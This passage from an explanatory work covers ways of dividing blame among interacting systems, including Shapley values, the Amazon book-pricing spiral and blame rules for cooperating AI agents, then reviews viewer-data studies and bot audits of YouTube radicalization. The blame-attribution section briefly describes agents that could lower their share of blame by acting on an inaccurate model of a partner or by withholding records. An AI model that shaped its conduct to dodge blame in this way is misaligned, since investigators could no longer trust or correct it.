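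Group figures can also hide interactions. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people and two exposures. Either exposure is enough to make the first person ill, while the second person becomes ill only after both. Each exposure alone therefore produces one case and the two together produce two, just as they would if they acted independently, with one affecting only the first person and the other only the second. So an investigator who finds no interaction between two platforms in group data cannot conclude that no viewer had to be exposed to both to be harmed. The 100 viewers assigned to interaction in the example are likewise a net figure, lowered by viewers for whom any one of several systems would have been enough.

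### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book to millions of dollars, almost entirely because of how they interacted. The biologist Michael Eisen described the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Both new copies came from established sellers, and the next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

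Eisen worked out the rules by watching the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to pass $23 million. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

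Neither rule does this when the other seller's price is fixed. If the other seller charges $40, bordeebook's rule sets a price of $50.82, profnath's sets $39.93, and the price stays there. Each rule also had a plausible business purpose. Eisen thought that profnath owned a copy and wanted to undercut its rival slightly. He suspected that bordeebook didn't own one, and that its markup would cover the cost of buying a copy if a customer ordered it. Neither program capped its price.

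If the baseline is a fixed price, removing either program stops the whole spiral, and adding either one alone produces none of it. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same pattern to explain why a group cannot pay all its members their full contributions. If a group produces 1 unit of value and every smaller group produces nothing, the whole unit is lost when any member leaves. Paying each member 1 would take more than the group has, so some system of weights is necessary.

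### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's solution was to imagine the members of a group joining one at a time, record how much each adds, and average each member's additions over every possible order. Three systems can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Search adds | Recommender adds | Feed adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, recommender, feed | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, feed, recommender | 10 | 110 | 20 |
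| Recommender, search, feed | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Recommender, feed, search | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Feed, search, recommender | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Feed, recommender, search | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 45 | 60 | 35 |

Each row adds up to 140, so the averages do too. There is a shortcut through the interaction effects, because the Shapley value divides each one equally among the systems that take part in it. Search gets its own 10, half of the 40 it shares with the recommender, half of the 10 it shares with the feed, and a third of the 30 that need all three: 10 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 45. For n systems, the general formula is:

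share of system i = sum over every group G without i of [g! (n − g − 1)! / n!] × [v(G and i) − v(G)]

Here v is the harm a group of systems produces, and g is the number of systems in G. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of G, and no others, join before i.

The argument for this particular average is that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's original list, which many later accounts present as four conditions:

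- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two systems that add the same amount to every group of the others get the same share.
- Null player: a system that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if investigators divide two harms separately, such as views of extremist videos and views of self-harm videos, each system's two shares add up to its share of the combined harm.

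Additivity is the hardest of these to defend as a principle of fairness. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) showed that additivity and the null-player condition can be replaced by one requirement, that a system's share must not fall if its added effect on every group stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

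The axioms make the Shapley value a consistent way to divide a harm, but it does not predict the result of any intervention. Shutting down search would prevent 90 cases, even though its share is 45. The method also discards some information about how the harm came about. Two recommendations that led a viewer to subscribe each get half, whether both were needed or either was enough. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases.

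### Objections to the Shapley value

The calculation needs a figure for every combination of systems: 8 for three systems and 1,024 for ten. Somebody has to switch the systems off in each combination or estimate what would have happened. No single company controls all the systems. Some combinations may also make no sense, such as a ranking program without the software that supplies it with items, and a team of AI agents may fail at its task when one agent is missing.

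The analyst can instead replace each system with a better-behaved version of itself. To calculate what a subset of the agents would have caused, for example, Mu and Najib assume that all the other agents act to make the harm as unlikely as possible. This avoids imagining a world without the system, but the analyst has to specify what good behavior would have been.

The shares can depend entirely on the choice of replacement. For the two booksellers, replacing each program with a fixed price divides responsibility for the price spiral about equally. If we instead replace each program in turn with one that exactly matches the other seller's price, prices still rise by 27% a cycle without profnath's rule but drift slowly downward without bordeebook's. Almost all of the responsibility then falls on bordeebook, although the programs and the price history are the same.

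The shares also depend on what counts as one system. Suppose the recommender in the three-system example consists of two programs, one that selects candidate videos and one that ranks them, and has no effect unless both run. If the analyst counts the programs as separate systems, each gets 37.5, so the recommender's combined share rises from 60 to 75. The share of search falls from 45 to about 36, and the feed's falls from 35 to about 29. A company could change its own bill and those of other companies by persuading an investigator to count the systems differently.

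Another objection is that the Shapley value ignores fault. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate this with two drivers who collide at an intersection, both traveling below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could not have prevented the collision by driving differently. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

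Economists who study liability have tried to bring fault back into the division of damages. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) looks for divisions that no group of wrongdoers could object to. For the three-system example, one reasonable test is that no group should pay for more harm than would have disappeared without it. Many divisions pass this test, and the search system's share could be anything from 10, the harm it adds on its own, to 90, the harm that disappears when it is removed. Dehez and Ferey choose among these divisions using weighted Shapley values, with weights that can reflect each party's degree of misconduct.

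*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that this matches a two-step procedure in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the example, suppose a court considers the recommender's operator three times as much at fault as each of the other two. Each system's share still includes all the viewers it produces alone, and the weights divide only the interaction effects. The recommender's share becomes 20 + 30 + 15 + 18 = 83, while search has 31 and the feed 26. However, a company with no fault would still be charged for the harm its system produced alone, so the court still has to decide first who is liable.

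*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) applies a similar argument to companies that fix prices together and must compensate their customers. It argues that people have long used the Shapley value to divide the costs and profits of joint ventures, and that the rationale applies at least as well to compensation. The method suits money well because the shares of a payment must add up to the total.

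Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value blames whoever contributes most to a task. How far it does so depends on the baseline. Suppose that one AI agent answers 900 customer questions, another answers 100, and each gets 2% wrong. If the baseline is that nobody answers, their shares are 18 errors and 2, although neither is more careless than the other. The objection is much weaker if the baseline is a competent agent with the same workload. If such an agent would also get 2% wrong, both shares are 0. If it would get 1% wrong, the shares are 9 and 1, which is a fair count of avoidable errors but still a poor measure of carelessness.

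### Which requirements conflict

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the Shapley value with four other ways of dividing blame among agents that cooperate over a series of steps. They divided the shortfall between the best result the agents could have achieved together and the result they got. Under marginal contribution, which is the removal method, each agent's blame is the improvement it could have made while the others acted as before. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight, regardless of how many orders of joining lead to it. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible while keeping each group's blame within what that group could have put right.

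Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced the fifth method, average participation. For every possible group of systems, it splits the improvement the group could have made into equal shares for the members who matter to the outcome, then averages each system's shares over all the groups. The table shows the results of applying the five methods to the invented figures, treating "switched off" as the best that each system could do. The last two columns give Triantafyllou and colleagues' general results.

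| Method | Search | Recommender | Feed | Total | Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | Better behavior never raises blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 90 | 110 | 70 | 270 | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | 45 | 60 | 35 | 140 | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 132.5 | No | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | 10 to 90 | 20 to 110 | 10 to 70 | 140 | Yes | No |
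| Average participation | 37.4 | 41.0 | 34.5 | 112.9 | Yes | In a weaker form |

Validity requires that total blame not exceed the shortfall, which protects agents as a group from over-blaming. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent's blame not rise when it changes its behavior in a way that leaves the result the same or better, with the other agents' behavior fixed. Without this second requirement, an agent might avoid an improvement to escape blame.

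Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy performance monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. Together, the agents earn nothing if both choose 0. They earn 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 0 and the other chooses 2. Otherwise they earn 0.9.

If both agents choose 0, the shortfall is 2, and symmetry and efficiency require each to take 1 unit of blame. If the first agent then switches to 1, the pair earns 0.9 whatever the second agent does, and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Because the second agent can no longer improve the outcome, the null-player condition gives it no blame, and the first agent must take all 1.1. The switch has therefore improved the outcome but raised the first agent's blame. A platform could be in the same position if it adopted a half-measure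 that left its partners unable to fix the rest.

In one simulation, an agent could override another agent's moves on a grid but incurred a penalty for doing so. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the overriding agent the least blame when it acted on an accurate model of its partner. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the agent could have reduced its blame by acting on an inaccurate model.

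A second simulation used four agents that always made the wrong choice. It varied how many of them would have had to change to correct the outcome. When a change by any one agent would have been enough, marginal contribution assigned each agent the whole shortfall. When at least two had to change, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigned more than the shortfall in total. The Shapley value's shares always added up to exactly the shortfall. Average participation never assigned more than the shortfall in total, but the amount fell as more agents had to change together.

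These comparisons assume that the investigator knows how every agent behaves. When the investigator had only estimates, the Shapley value calculated from them typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require that no agent get more blame than it would if the investigator knew the facts. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To meet the requirement, they consider every behavior that the evidence allows and give each agent the lowest blame that any of those behaviors would justify. For four simulated agents, this took about 92 seconds on a laptop, while the ordinary Shapley value took about 2 seconds.

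This caution leaves some blame unassigned, and the amount grows with the uncertainty. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the possible errors were fairly small. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame can encourage bad behavior. The caution could also encourage secrecy among competing platforms, because a company that withheld records from investigators would widen the range of behavior they had to consider and so lower its own share of the blame.

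## What records of real viewers show about YouTube

In March 2018, a newspaper essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci brought wide public attention to the claim that YouTube's recommender leads viewers to ever more extreme videos. Researchers have since checked the claim against comments, view counts and browsing records. They agree fairly well about what people watched, but less well about what led them to watch it.

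### The claim and its dates

Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, describes watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 election campaign to check quotations for an article. YouTube then began to recommend and automatically play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denials. Vox's *Why online politics gets so extreme so fast* (2018) recounts that she saw the same pattern with other topics. Videos of Hillary Clinton's rallies led to videos blaming the US government for the attacks of September 11, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) quotes her comparing YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving more sugary and fatty food as its customers' tastes adjust. The comparison combines two claims, that the recommender offers something stronger than the last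 video and that viewers come to want it.

Tufekci's test was informal, but Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, notes that a Wall Street Journal investigation came to similar conclusions. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, also supported the theory. Later in 2018, the research institute Data & Society published a report on the "Alternative Influence Network", a set of mostly right-leaning hosts who appear on one another's channels. Many accounts cite YouTube's own statement, from 2018 or earlier, that recommendations drive 70% of watch time. *Outside the system* (2026), a Byline Times article about the British far right, quotes the same figure. That figure covers all viewing on YouTube, and the share for extremist videos could be quite different.

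On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, but would leave them on the site. It later said that watch time from recommendations of these videos and of harmful misinformation had fallen by 50%. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) note in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* that nobody had independently checked the company's claims against records of what people watched. Most of the evidence from real viewers describes YouTube before this change or within two years of it. Even a panel study published in 2026 uses viewing records that end in August 2022.

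### Commenters who moved toward the far right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, had no viewing records, so they followed people who left comments. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, with 72 million comments from almost 6 million accounts. Established media ran 68 of the channels, which served as a comparison. The researchers sorted the rest into three groups:

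- 84 Alt-right channels, which promote white nationalism.
- 112 Alt-lite channels, whose hosts deny being white supremacists but flirt with similar ideas.
- 85 channels of the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views.

They then tracked, in later years, the accounts that had commented on videos from the two milder groups but not on Alt-right videos. Of the accounts that fit this description in 2017 and that the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video by then. That was more than 60,000 accounts, most of which had done so only once or twice. Among accounts that had commented only on media channels, around 5% went on to comment on an Alt-right video.

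About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups' videos, while no more than 6% came from the media channels. The 40% is higher than the share of the milder groups' commenters who moved to the Alt-right because those groups had far more commenters. The minority who moved was enough to make up much of the Alt-right's audience.

Comments are an imperfect substitute for views. The researchers checked 900 comments and found only 5 that criticized the video, so commenting usually meant approval. But people can watch for months before they comment, and they may not comment on channels in the order they found them.

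To see whether recommendations could explain the movement, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019. They simulated viewers who started at one channel and followed five recommendations at random. Simulated viewers who started on an Alt-lite channel and followed the related channels listed on channel pages came across an Alt-right channel about 1 time in 25. When they followed the recommendations shown beside videos, the rate was about 1 in 2,000, even though the simulation ignored recommendations that led outside the 349 channels, which made up at least three-quarters of the total.

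These simulations provide little evidence about the people who moved. The researchers did not log in, so YouTube could not personalize the recommendations. They also collected the recommendations months after YouTube's change, while the comments they had tracked were posted before it. They concluded that people were becoming radicalized on YouTube, but acknowledged that they had little insight into why.

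### Supply and demand

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, start their explanation with the audience rather than the recommender. They suggest that an audience for far-right video already existed but had little to watch. Television requires a studio and a staff, whereas one person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour and live on viewers' donations. Some of the likely viewers were men with little work, few social ties and many grievances. On this account, the commenters who moved to Alt-right channels were finding videos closer to what they already believed.

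Munger and Phillips examined 35 right-wing channels. Views of Alt-lite and Alt-right videos rose from 2013 but fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though these channels were uploading more. Views of mainstream conservative channels kept growing or leveled off. The decline in far-right viewing began about a year and a half before YouTube changed its recommender, so that change cannot have started it. Munger and Phillips hypothesize that many conservatives had watched the far right only because it was the closest match available, and left when better ones appeared.

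In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, Horta Ribeiro (2019) responded to an early draft of that paper, pointing out that YouTube had banned the Alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views, so the apparent decline might partly reflect their absence from the data. Horta Ribeiro also doubted that existing demand could explain why people kept moving from milder to more extreme channels, a pattern that looked more like fringe groups drawing in new people than hidden white supremacists finding what they wanted. Horta Ribeiro accepted that the commenter study had not shown that the algorithm was responsible, but added that it had not ruled this out either.

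Viewers' demand and YouTube's recommendations can both be but-for causes of the same viewing, and Munger and Phillips themselves list the recommender among the features that help small channels reach an audience. They mainly challenge the second half of Tufekci's claim, that YouTube changes what people want.

Few panel studies measure what people want or believe more than once. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) asked 1,100 US adults in August 2021, and again a year later, how willing they were to support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories for that year. The researchers compared 52 people whose answers became markedly more extreme with 286 whose answers changed little. The first group's videos contained 6.8% more angry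 language and 13% more language of grievance than the second group's. However, both measures fell in the first group during the year, which does not fit a steady shift toward stronger material.

Chandio and Nithyanand also asked whether changes in what channels produced came before or after changes in what people watched. Changes in production mostly came first, except for anger in the group that became more extreme, where production and viewing influenced each other. This gives supply a larger role than Munger and Phillips's account suggests, but the evidence is weak. The comparison of the two groups' viewing depends on 52 people, and its significance tests, which use 100,000 resampled video records per group, make the differences look more certain than they are. The viewing histories also don't show what YouTube recommended.

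### How panelists reached far-right videos

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses browsing records from a panel run by the research company Nielsen. The panel included 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019 and who together watched more than 21 million videos. In a typical month, about 0.05% of them watched mainly far-right channels. Far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. These percentages are small, but YouTube's audience is very large, and the researchers estimate that 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel in an average month.

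For each video, the researchers identified the page the person had visited immediately before.

| Page visited just before the video | Far-right videos | Center videos | Left videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| A website outside YouTube | 41.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| A channel's page | 6.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Search, on or off YouTube | 6.4% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
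| Other YouTube pages | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Far-right videos followed other videos slightly less often than left-leaning ones did. We might expect the opposite if the recommender had been unusually effective at sending people to the far right. The 36% figure only approximates the recommender's share. The homepage also displays recommendations, and adding it brings the total to 44%. But some people moved from one video to the next through a playlist or a link in the description rather than a recommendation. The researchers also could not follow people who had several browser tabs open, so they may have credited outside websites with some videos that YouTube had supplied.

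Hosseinmardi and colleagues reasoned that if the recommender pushed people toward extremes, far-right videos should be more common late in a viewing session and in longer sessions. They found neither pattern. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were slightly more common near the start. This counts against a rapid slide in one evening, like the one Tufekci described. It is weaker evidence about change over months, especially since 80% of sessions consisted of a single video.

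To look for slower change, the researchers tracked how viewers' main type of channel changed from month to month. About 2% of those who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels, a category that includes much of the Intellectual Dark Web, had moved to the far right a month later, compared with about 1% of those who mainly watched centrist channels. People who left the anti-woke group were more likely to go to the left, center or mainstream right than to the far right. Still, 2% a month could add up over a year, so this result does not clearly conflict with the movement that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found among commenters.

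Hosseinmardi and colleagues thought viewers' preferences were the better explanation, partly because of what people did outside YouTube. Those who mainly watched far-right channels were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. When someone opened a right-wing or far-right video straight after visiting a news site, that site was also right-wing or far-right about half the time. But the researchers said none of this could rule out the recommender as a cause.

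### What YouTube offered and who accepted

Chen and colleagues had more detailed data than the Nielsen panel provided. They recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension saved the YouTube pages that participants opened, including recommendations they did not click and whether they subscribed to the channel. The researchers classified some channels, such as David Duke's, as extremist and others as "alternative", meaning that they presented discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

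Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. In this sample, 0.6% is about seven people, so claims about the heaviest viewers depend on very few individuals. ADL, an American organization that monitors extremism, also used browser records in a report but called exposure to extremist channels "disturbingly common". Much of the difference is in emphasis, because 6% is a small minority of viewers but would be millions of Americans.

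Most views of extremist and alternative channels came from people who already subscribed to such channels. Subscribers to the channel being viewed accounted for 55% of extremist views, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85%. For alternative channels, the figures were 61% and 93%. Attitudes recorded two years earlier also predicted viewing. The researchers' model predicts 51 minutes of extremist videos a week for a person with the highest score for hostile sexism in 2018, and about 5 seconds for a person with the lowest.

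Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit hole" cases, which they defined strictly as a viewer following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel or to any other of its type. These cases made up 0.01% of video visits, but 3% of participants had at least one, and 1% had at least one that led to an extremist channel. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, and they warn that even very low rates could expose many vulnerable people on a platform of YouTube's size.

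The saved pages help separate what YouTube recommended from what viewers chose. YouTube very rarely recommended extremist or alternative channels on videos from mainstream news and ordinary channels. On extremist videos, extremist and alternative channels made up 54% of the recommendations shown and 74% of those viewers followed, so viewers chose them more often than their share of the list would suggest. More than half of the recommendations for extremist channels went to people who subscribed to none of them, though that group was far larger than the group of subscribers.

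Links from outside YouTube led to 47% of extremist views and 52% of alternative ones. The share for mainstream news was not much lower, at 42%, since people often reach videos of every kind from elsewhere. The extremist channels differed more in where the links came from. Visits to lightly moderated social sites such as Gab and 4chan preceded 9% of extremist views, a large share for sites with so few users.

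### What the last click leaves out

Last-click attribution, as advertisers call it, apportions responsibility by crediting each view entirely to the page that came just before it, so the shares add up to 100%. The method needs only browsing records and works well for some practical questions. For example, if YouTube wanted to show a warning to people arriving from outside websites, it could use the referral figures to see how many views the warning could affect.

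But last-click attribution doesn't measure how many views the recommender caused, because it doesn't consider what would have happened without the recommendation. In a hypothetical case, a woman follows one recommendation to an extremist channel and subscribes. Over the next six months she watches 50 more of its videos, 30 from the channel's page and 20 through links on a forum. Last-click attribution credits the recommender with 1 of the 51 views, or 2%. Yet all 51 depended on that recommendation if she would never have found the channel otherwise, and hardly any did if the forum would have led her to it the next day. Her browsing record can't show which is true, because it would be the same in both cases.

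This problem affects the strongest evidence for the view that extremist audiences sought out what they watched. Chen and colleagues knew whether participants subscribed to a channel, but not what had prompted them to subscribe. Someone who subscribed because of a recommendation in 2017 would appear in their 2020 data as a committed fan, and any later recommendation of that channel would not count as a rabbit hole under their test. They acknowledge that YouTube may have influenced participants before the 2019 change, and even before the 2018 survey of their attitudes. The resentment that predicted viewing could therefore partly result from earlier viewing.

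Most panels also omit recommendations that nobody clicks. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) points out this limitation and uses bots to address it. Chen and colleagues' extension captured the unclicked recommendations, but it could not show whether seeing a speaker's name beside several videos led someone to search for that speaker a week later. Last-click attribution would credit any resulting view to search.

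Crediting the last click can also give the recommender too much credit, because a viewer may click a recommendation for a video she was about to look for anyway. Other websites may also have influenced the recommendation. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), a study using automated accounts, notes that Google's privacy policy allows it to personalize recommendations using people's activity on other sites that carry its services. If reading a far-right news site made YouTube more likely to suggest a far-right video, the site would have contributed to the view but received none of the credit.

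Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe their referral figures as an upper bound on the views that the recommender could have caused, but this holds only for views that came directly from a recommendation beside a video. The recommender's causal contribution could be larger or smaller than 36% once subscriptions, the homepage and earlier exposure are also counted.

### Effects on other platforms

An outside link can result from a recommendation, as when someone finds a video through a YouTube recommendation and posts it on Reddit, where a stranger clicks on it. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) provide rare evidence about this connection in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*. They asked whether YouTube's January 2019 change affected which YouTube videos people shared on Twitter and Reddit.

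Their data covered about four months on either side of the announcement and included 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts. They tracked 6,752 videos that a classifier had labeled as conspiracy content, about 41,000 videos from the Alternative Influence Network, and about 86,000 videos from 80 channels that specialized in conspiracies. They used mainstream news videos for comparison. For each group, they used a statistical model to estimate whether sharing jumped or its trend changed after the announcement, adjusting for the total number of YouTube videos shared and the group's sharing the day before.

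After the announcement, sharing of the labeled conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day on both platforms, and sharing of the Alternative Influence Network's videos fell by about 0.3% a day. Sharing of mainstream news videos rose. Other researchers had found that YouTube was recommending the first two groups less often. Sharing of those videos plausibly fell because fewer people came across them on YouTube and posted them elsewhere. If so, some of the views that last-click attribution credits to Twitter or Reddit depended on YouTube's recommender.

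The decline may have had other causes. On February 1, a week after the announcement, YouTube removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' new uploads. That might explain some of the decline on Twitter, but it would not directly explain the similar decline on Reddit. YouTube also did not disclose which videos it had stopped recommending, and the researchers counted shares, not views.

By contrast, the model estimates that sharing of videos from channels that specialized in conspiracies rose by about 16% on Reddit after the announcement, with no significant change on Twitter. A simple comparison of averages shows a rise of 5% on Reddit and 29% on Twitter, so the result depends heavily on the model. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the channels may have switched to milder videos that YouTube would still recommend. Or YouTube may have filled the empty places in its recommendations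 with other videos from the same channels, in which case its change would have reduced one kind of conspiracy video and promoted another. Only YouTube has the records of what it recommended instead.

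## What bots show about YouTube's recommendations

Browsing records show which videos people opened, but usually not which others YouTube offered them. Bots can save every recommendation they receive, and researchers control each bot's watch history. But researchers must also decide how the bot picks its next video, and differences in that choice explain much of the disagreement between bot studies.

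### How a sock-puppet audit works

A sock puppet is an automated account that imitates a user so that researchers can record what a platform shows it. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, describe three steps that such audits share:

1. Train the account. The bot watches a set of videos from which YouTube can infer its tastes.
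2. Follow recommendations. The bot opens a starting video, records the recommendations beside it, opens one of them, and repeats the process.
3. Compare. The researchers test whether bots with different training or starting videos received different recommendations.

To study how the woman who watched a video about crime ended up on extremist channels, an auditor could train one bot on her viewing history and another on cooking videos. Both bots would then open the same crime video. If the first bot received more extremist recommendations, her history would be the likely reason.

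YouTube shows at least 40 recommendations beside each video, so a viewer can take 1,600 different paths in two clicks and more than 100 million in five. Each bot can follow only one path, because every video it watches changes its watch history. Auditors therefore replace the viewer's choices with a rule, such as always opening the first recommendation or picking one at random.

### Accounts without a history

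In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) studied 816 political channels, most of which had more than 10,000 subscribers. They and a third person sorted the channels by political type. They also collected the recommendations that YouTube showed on these channels to an anonymous visitor with no viewing history. They then used view counts to estimate how often viewers of one type of channel saw recommendations for another, since only YouTube has the true figures.

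The recommendations favored mainstream news. On center-left mainstream channels, 51% of recommendations were for other channels of the same type, 18% for partisan left channels and 11% for partisan right ones. Conspiracy and white identitarian channels received almost no recommendations from other types of channel. Viewers of conspiracy channels saw an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right channels, a type that includes Fox News, than viewers of partisan right channels saw for conspiracy channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube was more likely to steer people away from extremist videos than toward them.

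Critics objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had not tested personalization. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying radicalization on YouTube with his students, said they had used no model of user behavior, according to Tubefilter (2019). Quartz reports that Ledwich and Zaitsev defended their work by saying they did not expect a "drastic difference" between anonymous and logged-in visitors, based on a description of the recommender that YouTube's engineers had published. But McCann points out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that the same description lists the user's watch history among the recommender's inputs.

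Ledwich also replied, in an interview reported by Columbia Journalism Review, that much of the research supporting the radicalization theory had used anonymous data too. This is true of the simulated viewers in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of commenters, which weakens their simulation but doesn't make Ledwich's any stronger.

McCann would limit the finding to people who are new to YouTube. That seems right, and the narrower finding is still useful. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) deliberately used bots with no watch history to study the default path through YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. But Tufekci's claim was about what YouTube recommends after it has learned what a person watches.

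Few of the early studies could test this. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covered 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommender leads to problematic videos, and only four accounted for personalization. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. One of those two was Ledwich and Zaitsev's, and the other used the Nielsen browsing panel.

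This count makes YouTube look worse than the underlying evidence does. The review treats all the studies as equal in quality, and their subjects range from vaccines to videos unsafe for children. It also counts a recommendation from one problematic video to another as a pathway to problematic content. The review would therefore implicate a recommender that only offered people more of what they were already watching, even if nobody moved on to anything more extreme.

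One early study that did personalize its accounts, *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab. Of the three, only YouTube promoted extreme content after an account had viewed far-right material.

### One audit, two headlines

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is the largest audit with trained accounts. It used 100,000 sock puppets, divided into five groups from very left to very right. Each bot watched 100 videos with its group's political slant, for 30 seconds each.

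To place a video on a political scale, the researchers looked at who had tweeted it. They counted how many well-known politicians and commentators of the left (L) and the right (R) those people followed, and calculated:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video with a count of 80 on the right and 20 on the left would have a slant of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers classed anything 0.6 or higher as very right.

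After training, the bots first recorded their homepages. The top recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right bots and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 48% and 34%. So YouTube had tailored its recommendations to the bots' politics, though it also showed them plenty of other material.

Each bot then opened a starting video, chosen at random from all the training videos, and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. Over those 20 steps, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right bots watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The average slant of the very-left videos that very-left bots watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79. The researchers detected no such shift among the three more moderate groups.

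These tiny changes are weaker evidence against a rabbit hole than they seem. The 0.77 and 0.79 are averages of videos that already counted as very right, so they could not have fallen below 0.6 or risen above 1. They can't show whether a bot moved from moderate videos to very-right ones. The share of videos that were very right is a better measure of that. Among very-right bots, this share rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one recommendation but was down to about 1.4 times after 20, which is not what we would expect if the bots were moving steadily toward very-right videos.

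Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels compiled by earlier researchers. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Yet 36% of the bots encountered at least one of these channels along the trail. The rate was 40% for very-right bots and 32% for left and center bots.

Both sets of numbers can be correct because a small chance adds up over many videos. If each of 20 videos has an independent 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, about a third of bots will see at least one such video (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%), even if the chance never grows. The 36% therefore measures how widespread contact was, and only the rise from 1.2% to 2.5% is evidence that recommendations got worse along the way.

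Haroon and colleagues reported that at least 97% of recommendations were harmless by this measure, and that more than one bot in three was sent to a problematic channel. A newspaper could accurately report either finding. Haroon and colleagues called the rise "not a dramatic increase" but the appearance of such channels "disturbing". Iyer (2023), in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, led with a third finding, that very-right bots received more like-minded and more problematic recommendations than the other groups.

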